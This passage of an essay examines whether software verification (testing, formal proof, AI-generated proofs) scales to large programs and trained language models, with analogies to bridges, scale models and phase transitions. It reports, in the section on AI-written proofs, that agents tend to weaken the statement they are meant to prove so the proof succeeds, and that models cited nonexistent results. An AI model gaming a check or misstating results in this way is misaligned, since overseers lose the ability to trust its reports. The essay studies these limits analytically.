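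Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000.

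Program size doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so a ten-line program and a ten-million-line program need the same number of clean runs if testers treat both as black boxes. The test is so long because the system is allowed to fail so rarely.

The number of copies in use affects that requirement. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A single aircraft could have a failure rate a thousand times higher for the same total risk. Running more copies of a program can therefore raise the required reliability beyond what testing can demonstrate, even though the program is unchanged.

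Test time also depends on how often the system acts. A flight controller responds ten times a second or more. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. They add that slow systems can rarely be tested this quickly.

One way engineers have tried to learn more from limited testing is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli try this on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first fix and the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from real large systems in which about a third of the faults each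 caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is because some inputs are hard for everybody.

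Testers can still find bugs in very large systems. Donaldson worked mainly on formal verification for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs, because fuzzing worked on projects with millions of lines of code. But he gave up any guarantee about the bugs that fuzzing misses.

### The case against program proof

A formal proof can cover every input to a program, but *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that formal verification would never work on real programs.

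Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, reuse it and find the mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that nobody would read the proof of a program with such care, because it would be long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof.

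De Millo and colleagues also rejected the idea that verifiers could start with small algorithms and work up to large systems. An algorithm's specification is short, can stay the same for centuries and is useful in many places. A working business system's specification may be as long as the system itself and may change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They called these "differences in kind" and compared them to the difference between babysitting a sleeping child for an hour and raising a family of ten.

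The differences they describe are real, but they're caused by the messiness of the task, not the length of the program. A payroll program is messy because the pay rules are messy. A 50-line script that calculates one library's late fees can be messy for the same reason, while a very long program for factoring large numbers could have a one-sentence specification. Size is easy to blame because programs for messy tasks tend to be long.

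Their point about change is harder to dismiss. Changing a single line can wreck a program, so a proof about one version may be worthless for the next. In 1979 they could also point out that nobody had verified any working production system. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini still wrote that the set of problems for which proof gave practically complete assurance was "now empty".

### A kernel and a compiler

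Two projects then did what De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible. The first was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's memory and which other programs may run). In 2009 its developers finished proving that its code matches its specification. According to Donaldson, the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and the main proofs about 165,000. The seL4 team estimated the total effort at about 20 person-years, including building the tools they needed.

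The other was CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Its proof shows that the translation preserves the program's behavior. Donaldson gives about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof. Its chief developer, Xavier Leroy, estimated that the work took roughly three person-years.

People can trust seL4 without reading its 165,000 lines of proof, because the small core of a program called a proof assistant checks each logical step. This answers most of the argument about readers. There is also independent evidence that such proofs work. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to eleven C compilers and found errors in every one. In CompCert, which has such a proof, the errors were all in parts that the proof did not cover.

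De Millo and colleagues were right, though, about how much work changes require. When the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proved. That is far slower than the exponential growth of path testing, but it still makes large proofs laborious. Even if proof length grew only in proportion to code length, verifying a million lines of code at seL4's rate would take about 2,300 person-years.

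Automatic provers need less human work, but size causes problems for them too. Donaldson describes proofs that stop working after someone renames a variable. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, working on a formally verified system for authorising users, reported that such failures became more common as the code grew and eventually delayed releases.

### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the scarcity of verified software more to the work of writing proofs by hand than to any limit in the theory. The amount of work required has fallen very quickly. The paper lists a system from 2020 that could prove 19.4 per cent of a set of 501 theorems from CompCert, and one from 2024 that could prove 48.3 per cent of a smaller selection. Donaldson dates the turning point to late 2025, when he found that the best general models had become much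 better at formal proof.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel. The work took 102 days, including building their framework, and they found 11 bugs in the kernel. Earlier researchers often designed programs so that they could verify them, but xv6's programmers had not written it with verification in mind.

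| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8,700 | 165,000 | about 19 | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert compiler | 6,000 | 32,000 | about 5 | about 3 person-years |
| xv6 kernel | 6,657 | 1.6 million | about 240 | 102 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers what the processor does within individual instructions and with several cores running at once, but it does not show that the kernel will always produce an output, or that one program can't leak data to another. Still, the xv6 proof is about ten times as long as seL4's and took a small fraction of the time, because length matters much less when a machine writes and checks the proof.

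Prices for smaller jobs support the same conclusion. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports about $140 in model fees for a proof of roughly 2,000 lines, or 7 cents a line. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of verified security software has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40.

AI sometimes writes bad proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two models failed on a theorem from seL4 that human experts prove in three steps, and they cited supporting results that don't exist. Those models had about a minute of reasoning time. An agent that can run the proof assistant gets an error as soon as it cites a nonexistent result, and can try again.

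The specification is now the harder part. De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal too. A proof assistant can't check that step. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encoder that passed every proof but was correct for only one setting, because nobody had specified the others. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken the statement they are supposed to prove if that makes the proof succeed. It recommends that human experts keep control of the specification.

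Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant of the same name, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the widely used zlib compression library and proved the new version correct. The central theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that copied the data without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem, so it matters that the new version also passed zlib's ordinary tests. Bowne and Spindler, in *Formally Verified Code* (2026), report that 105 million fuzzing runs then found two bugs, both outside the part that the proof covered.

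### Bridges that grew

In his *Two New Sciences* of 1638, Galileo explained why nobody can build a giant by enlarging a man. If every length grows by a factor of k, weight grows by k³, but the cross-section that carries it grows only by k². The stress, or load per unit of area, therefore grows by k.

A stone column 10 metres high exerts a pressure of about 0.25 megapascals on its base. At 100 metres the pressure is 2.5 megapascals, however thick the column is. The stress rises smoothly with height, but the column stands until the stress exceeds the strength of the stone, and then it breaks. In Adler's terms, the difference between a standing column and a heap of rubble is a superficial difference of kind, and an engineer can calculate the threshold beforehand.

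The calculation only helps if it uses the bridge's actual size. The designers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet (about 490 to 550 metres) but kept the weight estimate for the shorter span. The bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 workers.

In a 1977 study of bridge failures, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker found a recurring pattern. A type of bridge succeeds, and engineers build larger versions using the same rules. Those rules leave out some effect because it was too small to matter in the early versions. As the bridges grow, the effect becomes decisive, and a bridge collapses even though it is as strong as the rules require.

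The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the best-known example. Its main span was 853 metres long, but its deck was only 12 metres wide, with side girders 2.4 metres deep. The designers had checked it against the steady push of a strong wind and found it safe. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour set the deck twisting. The twisting drew more energy from the wind, and the bridge broke apart.

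This failure depended on the stiffness and shape of the deck, not on length alone. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier, has a much longer main span of 1,280 metres and is still standing. Its deck is more than twice as wide, with trusses about three times as deep. Engineers who plotted failures against length would have missed this difference. Wind had already wrecked several lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century.

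Littlewood and Strigini give the common advice to change a trusted design as little as possible, so that experience with the old version counts in favour of the new one. Sibly and Walker's pattern is a problem for this advice because the bridge builders mostly followed it. Each bridge was only somewhat larger than the last, and each success made the design rules look more reliable. Small steps are reassuring only if someone also monitors the quantities that the rules leave out.

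Bridge builders, unlike programmers, can allow for effects they have overlooked by making a structure several times stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works only when a system responds smoothly to some identifiable stress, which software normally doesn't.

### Testing a small model of a large thing

Engineers use small models to predict how large structures will behave, but simply scaling a structure down often gives the wrong answer. By Galileo's law, a bridge at one-fiftieth scale has only one-fiftieth of the stress from its own weight, so it may stand when the real one would fall. Engineers who study earth dams solve this by spinning the model in a centrifuge. At fifty times normal gravity, a model at one-fiftieth scale has the same stresses as the full-size dam.

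For air and water, the quantity to match is often the Reynolds number,

Re = vL/ν,

where v is the speed of the flow, L is the length of the object and ν measures how strongly the fluid resists flowing. It compares the fluid's momentum with its stickiness. Two objects of the same shape and the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow around them, whatever their size, as long as no other effect, such as waves or the compression of the air, comes into play.

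A car 4 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 8 million, since the kinematic viscosity of air, ν, is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A model one-tenth as long would need a wind of 300 metres per second in the same air to match it. That is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses and the flow changes for another reason. American aircraft researchers got round this in the 1920s with a wind tunnel that held air at 20 times normal pressure. This lowered ν by a factor of 20, so a one-twentieth model gave the right flow at normal speed.

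Ships are harder because they push through waves as well as overcome friction. The waves depend on another combination of speed and length, the Froude number, v/√(gL), where g is the strength of gravity. For a 100-metre ship that travels at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model makes the right wave pattern at 2 metres per second. To match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second.

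No speed satisfies both conditions. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude therefore treated friction separately. He towed the model at the speed that gave the right waves, measured the total drag and subtracted the friction, which he estimated from experiments with flat planks. He scaled up the remainder and added a separate estimate of friction on the full-size hull. Naval architects still use a refined version of this method.

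Froude could do this because he knew that drag has two main parts and which quantity governs each. The other successful methods also depended on knowledge that the failed check had not required, such as how a loop repeats, which components of a network are interchangeable or how stiff a bridge deck is. Faster computers made it possible to test Dijkstra's 27-digit multiplier exhaustively, but not the 64-digit multipliers that came later, and nobody has made it practical to test every path through a large program. Size defeated those checks, and people replaced them with checks that use the system's structure or the right variable. The exception is the requirement of one failure in a billion hours, which practical black-box testing cannot establish even for a ten-line program.

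## Is a large model a different kind of object from a program?

Size alone made it impractical to test a 27-digit multiplier or every path through a program, but neither the multiplier nor the program became a different kind of object. Several writers think a language model differs from a program because nobody wrote it. If they are right, software checks could fail on a model of any size because of how it was made.

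### The case that it is

In a 2024 essay, David Manheim called AI "a different type of thing". He started from the contrast between instructions a programmer writes and numbers a training algorithm sets.

Manheim thinks this removes several checks. A model has no author, so nobody reviews it to see whether it was written correctly. Unit tests compare the output of one small piece of a program with an answer chosen in advance, but nobody decided in advance what each piece of a model should do. Programmers fix a program by editing its source code and rebuilding it. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and training algorithm, but developers who want a change usually leave both alone and train the model further or reword the prompt.

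Boyd Kane (2025), in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, lists beliefs, mostly about bugs, that are true of regular software and, in his view, false of AI. A fault in a program is in its code, and a careful reader can follow the steps that led to it. Kane traces almost all of a model's bad behaviour to its training data, and to the combined effect of large parts of that data rather than any single bad document. He calculates that reading one popular dataset, FineWeb, which has about 11 trillion words, would take over 85,000 years at 250 words a minute.

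A programmer who fixes a bug can expect it to stay fixed, but developers who retrain a model to remove a behaviour know only that it is gone for the prompts they tried, and another prompt may bring it back. Kane also rejects the hope that a team could divide up a model so that each member understands one small part. Large programs depend on this kind of division, because engineers can verify a part once and then reuse it.

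Old software also has a track record. Some readers disputed Kane's remark that old software is more reliable than new. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, he explained that he meant code that has survived 20 years of use. People could come to trust a model in the same way if its developer left it unchanged for 20 years. In practice, developers replace models quickly, and one version's record doesn't carry over to the next.

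The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM (2022), argues that AI is turning into a kind of natural science. Engineers design things for a purpose, but researchers had begun to study large models as if they were natural objects. Some suspected that the image generator DALL-E had a secret language. Others discovered that GPT-3 reasoned better when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Civil engineers, he points out, would not celebrate finding that a bridge did something they hadn't designed it to do.

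Kambhampati expects that we will lose the strongest check, "correct by construction", where the method of building a system guarantees that it works. He thinks large models are unlikely to allow provable guarantees of accuracy, transparency or fairness. People can't prove that they will behave well either, so society relies on fines and prison. He asks what the equivalent would be for a model.

In 2003 Leslie Lamport, a pioneer of program verification, warned that the future of computing might belong to biology rather than logic. Kambhampati uses this warning as an example, but he acknowledges that Lamport was mostly worried about complex software that people had written by hand, which weakens the link to trained models.

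A model that can't be proved correct can still be verified in the broad sense of gathering evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could observe that it did. AI researchers are better placed than those doctors because they can copy a model exactly, change one number and run it again.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the opposite history, in which AI was a science when researchers wanted a theory of thinking and became engineering once they could get results from enormous networks without one. The two accounts differ mostly in how they use the word "science". In both, developers can build these models without understanding how they work, which is the fact that matters for inspection.

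### The case that it isn't

A model is a file of numbers, and ordinary code multiplies and adds them to produce each output. Manheim denied that the output comes from executing code. A commenter replied that it comes only from executing code, and that even the randomness in a model's answers comes from a standard library function. On this view, software has always consisted of instructions and data, and a model has an unusual amount of data. Another commenter noted that someone could write all the parameters into the program as constants, which would make the model part of one very long program.

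Manheim compared models to wedding photographs, which depend on software although nobody calls them software. The comparison doesn't work well because people run models on inputs, as they do programs but not photographs.

Another critic asked whether the chess engine Stockfish should count as software while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, should not. Both take a position and return a good move. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a small neural network to judge positions, so Manheim's distinction would class part of Stockfish as software and part of it as something else.

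The critics also thought Manheim had described ordinary software too favourably. They argued that programs fail because of odd combinations of input, code and hardware, that many have no unit tests, and that their owners leave plenty of known bugs unfixed. Kane similarly concedes in a footnote that his generalisations about software don't hold for parallel code and distributed systems.

Unit tests can work on a model, too. If a tester fixes the random numbers and the rest of the setup, the same prompt gives the same answer every time. But the result is harder to generalize to other inputs than it would be for a program. A programmer who tests a tax function at a price of £100 can read the code and see that the same line handles £101. Nobody has a comparable argument that a language model will give an equivalent answer to a slightly reworded prompt.

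David Manheim accepted part of the criticism. In a sequel written with help from Abram Demski, he quotes a reader, gjm, who had put the point better by saying that AI is software in roughly the sense that a person is chemistry. Chemical reactions keep a friend alive, but we rarely use them to explain the friend's decisions.

The sequel places AI at the end of a series that runs from tools through machines, electric devices and electronics to digital computers. Manheim counts a step in the series as a real break if it requires people to use new concepts. Programmers, for example, needed concepts that circuit designers didn't have, such as the finite state machine. He thinks deep learning requires a similar rethink. As further evidence, he notes that some people who write prompts for language models or study the mathematics of networks write no code.

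The workforce's lack of programming skill is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because plenty of accountants build elaborate spreadsheets and can't program either. Manheim's claim that new concepts are needed is a more serious argument, and it resembles the test of new explanatory variables. But Manheim doesn't supply those concepts, so the test remains unmet.

Even if researchers found a better way to think about large models, the old checks would still work on the layer they were made for. Engineers still test the chips that software runs on, and a unit test can still show that code multiplies a model's numbers correctly, though not whether the model gives good medical advice.

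Gjm also compared AI to a monstrous spreadsheet, which is unusual software that people debug in unusual ways, and wrote that AI is like that, "but more so". Manheim replied that they disagree about whether "more so" means evolution or revolution, and that the horrendous spreadsheets he dealt with in finance never required new concepts. The question is whether the difference is one of degree or kind, and the spreadsheet example is a reason to look at systems of several sizes.

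Manheim also writes in the sequel that every large software project has people who understand at least big parts of it, and that deep learning doesn't require such people. He adds in a comment that building a system out of separate networks might help somewhat, but each network would still be hard to understand. A commenter with experience of complex hardware and software objects that nobody understands those systems either. The commenter says that a small bug can take several specialists weeks to isolate, and that engineers never find the cause of some rare bugs. Engineers instead measure how often the system fails, and the commenter thinks this method would carry over to AI almost unchanged, except that several AI systems might fail together.

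### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often cited on the other side of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim that a model is the same kind of object as a program. A later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that it doesn't sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. It also says that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that flattering chatbots' harm to some users' mental health surprised most observers. A technology can therefore be normal in this sense and also new in Manheim's. Electricity, for example, was hardly a larger version of steam power.

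Narayanan and Kapoor's view matters more for the second step of the argument, that existing checks will fail on a new kind of object. They think that AI's benefits and risks appear when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its power should lie outside the system. They believe people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and such control doesn't seem to them to be particularly hard or to require a scientific breakthrough.

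If a bank lets a model propose payments, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any payment above £500, and engineers can read, test and prove those lines correct using existing methods. The proof doesn't require any analysis of the model, but it assumes that the model has no other way to move money. It also doesn't show whether a £400 payment was sensible.

Critics doubt that the label "normal technology" fits AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular because people want it to be true. The reply calls for urgent technical progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan expects chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI, and asks how such a system could be normal.

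This second objection shows that outside controls have trouble when the rule they must enforce is hard to state. A payment limit is easy to state, but a rule that blocks every bad business decision would have to specify most of what makes a decision good.

### Origin and size

Most of these arguments compare a small or medium-sized program with a very large model, and the two differ both in size and in whether they were written or trained. Separating these differences gives four cases. For written software, the small example is a ten-line script and the large one is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For trained systems, the small example is a network with a couple of hundred thousand parameters that has learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The large one is a frontier language model, one of the most capable available.

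| System | Reading the mechanism | Exhaustive testing | Proof | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line script (written, small) | Yes | Only if it has few possible inputs | Usually | Finds common faults |
| Linux kernel (written, large) | Yes, in parts, by many people | No | Of selected parts | Finds common faults |
| Modular-addition network (trained, small) | Yes, after a research project | Yes, 12,769 pairs | Yes, by testing every pair | Works, but unnecessary |
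| Frontier language model (trained, large) | Only fragments so far | No | Only of narrow properties | Finds common faults |

Nobody chose the small network's numbers, and a person who opens the file sees nothing that looks like addition. Manheim's description of how people make AI fits this network, yet it is one of the easiest systems in the table to verify, because it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and a laptop can try them all in about a second. The difference between written and trained systems is already fully present in a network this small, so scale can't be the cause.

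Small size doesn't guarantee that a written program can be verified either. A ten-line script can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Computers have tried every starting number up to more than 10²⁰ and the script has always stopped, but no one has proved that it always will.

Training doesn't by itself make a system unreadable. As one of Manheim's commenters pointed out, lenders have used statistical models to judge borrowers since the 1950s. A simple credit score might add ten numbers, for income, missed payments and so on, and although an algorithm fitted those numbers to data, anyone can see why an applicant was refused. The modular-addition network is harder to read, but researchers eventually found the method it uses. A frontier model has millions of times as many parameters as that network.

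A model with more parameters takes longer to read, just as a program with more lines does. At five seconds a line, one person could read the roughly 40 million lines of Linux in about 28 working years. Reading the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 at five seconds each would take nearly two million working years. The reader would also learn very little, because a single parameter, unlike a line of code, usually has no meaning by itself.

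The Linux programmers made their system easier to read by dividing it into named parts and stating what each should do for the others. Training only adjusts a network's numbers to reduce an error, so it need not produce such parts or descriptions. This hardly matters for a small network, because a tester can try every input instead. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test.

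Kane's point about bugs that return illustrates how origin and size work together. Suppose the small network gives a wrong answer for 40 + 90 and its developer trains it further. The extra training may change every parameter and could spoil some other sum. This problem comes from training, but the network is small enough that the developer can recheck all 12,769 pairs within a second. The developer of a language model faces the same problem but can rerun only a sample of possible inputs.

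Large written programs are easier to verify than large trained systems because a programmer who changes a printer driver can often show that the change doesn't affect the file system. Increasing a system's size therefore hinders verification more when the system is trained than when it is written, even though size didn't cause the difference between the two kinds of system.

Other ways of building AI might not avoid this opacity. A commenter on Manheim's sequel recalls a 2012 talk about neural networks whose units would each do something a person could interpret. The commenter concluded that such a network would become as opaque as any other once it had learned enough, and that a system built from logical rules would too. If that is right, part of the difficulty comes from how complicated the world is, and a hand-written program that captured as much of it would also be very hard to read.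 This is hard to test because nobody has written such a program.

### The missing specification

None of the checks in the table can show whether a system is correct until someone specifies what it should do. One line of mathematics is enough for the modular-addition network, but specifying what a language model should do can be hard even for a single request.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend pours or buys a cup, and doesn't bring a bag of raw beans or take a cup from a stranger. People don't have to specify this to each other. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring how much an AI system's interpretation of a request differs from what the person meant, which they say no major benchmark does.

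Programming requests are underspecified in the same way. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, considers the instruction "fix the authentication bug", which leaves open which authentication system to fix, what counts as fixed and which security properties the fix must preserve. The firm then tries a request that looks exact: a Python translation of a C function that adds one to a whole number.

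In C, an int usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and the language doesn't define what happens if a program adds one to that maximum. Python integers have no fixed maximum, so a translator from C to Python has to decide whether the user wanted the limit.

Not all of this is due to scale. People often train a system because they can't specify the task. The commenter who recalled the 2012 talk also describes how computational linguists largely gave up on writing a formal grammar of English and found it easier to let programs learn from sentences that people had parsed by hand. Even a small spam filter with one narrow job has this problem, because nobody can state exactly what spam is.

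The owner of a spam filter can collect a few thousand emails and have people label them, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't collect examples of every use, because users keep inventing new ones. A hospital might use the model to summarise patient notes while a teenager uses the same model to practise Spanish, and a good answer for one would be a bad answer for the other. OpenAI has published a long statement of how its models should behave since 2024, so Manheim's claim that year that new models have no specification at all is too strong. But applying such a document takes judgment, and it can't list the right answer to every question.

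This breadth comes from the training data and from what users ask, and it is only loosely related to parameter count. The smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, also accepts any text, but few people wanted medical advice from it, so the lack of a specification mattered little. That lack began to matter as models became more capable and people gave them more kinds of work.

Even when a model has no general specification, a narrow use of it can have one. A firm that uses a model only to sort invoices into twelve categories can write down the right answer for each of 3,000 invoices. If the model sorts them all correctly, the earlier formula for clean runs puts its error rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that future invoices resemble the sample. The firm has then verified the model for that one use, and the result doesn't carry over to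 the hospital's use.

### Adler's categories applied

The difference in origin fits Adler's definition of a radical difference of kind, because a training algorithm either set a system's numbers or it didn't, and adding lines to a script never makes it a trained system. But this is a difference in history. If someone worked out a language model's numbers by hand, the file would be identical and just as hard to read. A trained model is harder to check because it usually comes without the plan that a programmer would have left behind. Growth doesn't cause that problem, since the ten-number credit score was trained too.

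Being too large to test exhaustively is a difference of degree, because the size at which exhaustive testing becomes impractical depends on the tester's computer and available time. Difficulty of reading also seems to be a difference of degree, increasing from the credit score to the small network to the frontier model. Researchers might still find a size at which trained networks abruptly become unreadable, but Manheim, Kane and Kambhampati don't identify one in their arguments.

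Breadth of use is the best candidate for a superficial difference of kind. A tool that people use for almost any job needs a different sort of specification from a tool for one job, and a model may become the first sort of tool by getting good enough at enough things. The difference would then depend on ability, which better data or training methods can raise without increasing the parameter count.

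## Does the comparison with phase transitions hold?

People who expect a trained network to change abruptly at some critical size often borrow the idea from physics, where heated water changes little until it boils. Physicists use specific measurements to identify such changes, and researchers can make the same measurements on neural networks.

### Control parameters and order parameters

Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, describe the best-studied phase transitions as sudden changes between stable states of matter as a parameter varies smoothly. This parameter, such as temperature or pressure, is called the control parameter. The order parameter is a measured quantity that shows which phase the system is in, and its behaviour changes abruptly at the critical value of the control parameter.

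In iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation. The atoms act as small magnets, and at room temperature enough of them line up for a piece of iron to stay magnetised by itself. The magnetisation falls as the iron heats up, reaching zero at 1,043 kelvin (770 °C). Just below that temperature, the magnetisation is proportional to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power of about 0.32, so making the difference ten times smaller roughly halves the magnetisation. Physicists call this a continuous transition because the magnetisation reaches zero without a jump.

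Boiling is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. At ordinary pressure, water becomes about 1,600 times less dense when it turns to steam, and both phases can coexist at the boiling point.

But water can also go from liquid to gas without boiling. Menon and Callender describe heating it past 647 kelvin under high pressure, lowering the pressure below 22 megapascals, and then cooling it. Its density changes smoothly throughout. Whether the change between the same two states is abrupt can therefore depend on the route, so a striking difference between an early small model and a recent large one is poor evidence of a sharp threshold.

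### Why only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp change

Physicists calculate a material's behaviour from its free energy, F = −kT ln Z, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Z adds up one term, exp(−E/kT), for each state the material can be in, with E the energy of that state. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them does too, and so does its logarithm. A true jump or kink therefore requires infinitely many particles, which no real material has. This conclusion was once so controversial that the physicist Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a 1937 meeting (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011, *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*).

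A single atomic magnet can point up or down. If H is the strength of an outside magnetic field relative to the jostling from heat, the atom's average direction is tanh H, a smooth curve from −1 (down) to +1 (up). In the extreme case where N atoms always point the same way, their average direction is tanh(NH). In a weak field with H = 0.01, the average is 0.01 for one atom, 0.76 for a hundred atoms, and almost exactly 1 for a thousand. The curve gets steeper as N grows, but it is smooth for every N.

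Philosophers disagree about the role of the infinite system in the explanation. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that nature contains real discontinuities and that physics needs infinite idealisations to represent them, because a smooth curve cannot do so however steep it is. One of his examples is a dripping tap, where one mass of water becomes two. The equations for a continuous fluid break down at the instant the water separates, but they correctly give its shape just before and after.

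Batterman was answering Craig Callender, who argued in 2001 that physicists take thermodynamics too seriously when they insist on a literal singularity. Callender held that boiling in a finite kettle only approximates one. Butterfield takes a position between them in *Less is Different* (2011). He agrees that the sharp change cannot be deduced without the infinite limit, but denies that the limit is physically real. He and Bouatta hold that the real novelty is a weaker kind, which already appears in large finite systems.

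Batterman concedes that the numbers for a large finite system may come close to those for an infinite one. That is enough for most verification, because an engineer needs to know how narrow the range is over which the system changes, and in a finite system that range has a definite width. The infinite limit doesn't show that nobody can calculate what a large finite system will do. Still, it would be unfair to reject phase transitions in AI just because every model is finite.

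### A random graph joins up

The simplest phase transition to calculate occurs in a random network, a purely mathematical object. Each pair of the network's n points has the same small probability of being linked, chosen so that a point has c links on average. A component is a set of points that are all connected, directly or through others. The giant component, if there is one, contains a fixed share S of all the points, however large n gets.

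A point is outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it. In a very large graph the number of links that do so follows a Poisson distribution with mean cS, so the probability of having none is exp(−cS). This probability must equal the share of points left outside, 1 − S, which gives

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies this equation, and it is the only solution when c is 1 or less. When c is above 1, a second solution appears, and *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) proves that a single giant component of that size exists. S is 0 at c = 0.9, about 0.18 at c = 1.1, and about 0.80 at c = 2. *Introduction to graphs* derives that S is roughly 2(c − 1) just above c = 1, so the transition is continuous, with S rising from 0.

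The control parameter here is c, the average number of links per point. Adding points while keeping c at 0.9 never produces a giant component. The extra points only sharpen the transition that occurs as c varies.

Growth does cause the transition if it raises c. Suppose any two residents of a town know each other with probability 1 in 1,000. In a town of 900, people know 0.9 others on average, and a rumour dies out within a small circle. In a town of 2,000 with the same probability, the average is about two, and 80 per cent of the residents belong to one connected group. This is a good model of what believers in a critical model size have in mind, and it is a superficial difference of kind in Adler's sense. But predicting this effect of growth requires knowing that acquaintances increase with population.

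Small graphs blur the change. Nachmias and Peres, in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, describe a range around c = 1, with a width of about n^(−1/3), in which the largest component has roughly n^(2/3) points and varies a lot from one graph to the next. Leaving out constant factors, that gives:

| Points in the graph | Width of the blurred range | Largest component within it | Share of all points |
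|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 million | 0.1% |

With 1,000 points, even c = 0.9 and c = 1.1 are barely outside the range where the transition is blurred. *The scaling window for a random graph with a given degree sequence* (Hatami and Molloy, 2009) shows that this range widens when some points have very many links.

### A transition in the cost of checking

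In the random graph, the transition changes the system. The well-known problem 3-SAT is closer to the claim about large models, because a transition there changes how much work it takes to check something.

A 3-SAT formula combines true-or-false variables into clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true", each of which holds if at least one of its three parts does. A solver has to find values for the variables that make every clause hold, or prove that there are none. Some model checkers translate a question like "can this program reach a forbidden state within 50 steps?" into a similar formula. Any values the solver finds then describe a bug, while a proof that there are none shows that the program cannot reach that state within 50 steps.

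When the clauses are generated at random, the control parameter is the number of clauses per variable, and the order parameter is the proportion of formulas that have a solution. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, this proportion falls from almost all to almost none, and the fall gets steeper as the number of variables grows. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that formulas near this point were also the hardest for a standard solver. The solver soon finds one of many solutions when there are few clauses, and soon runs into contradictions when there are many. In between, it follows long sequences of choices that almost satisfy the formula.

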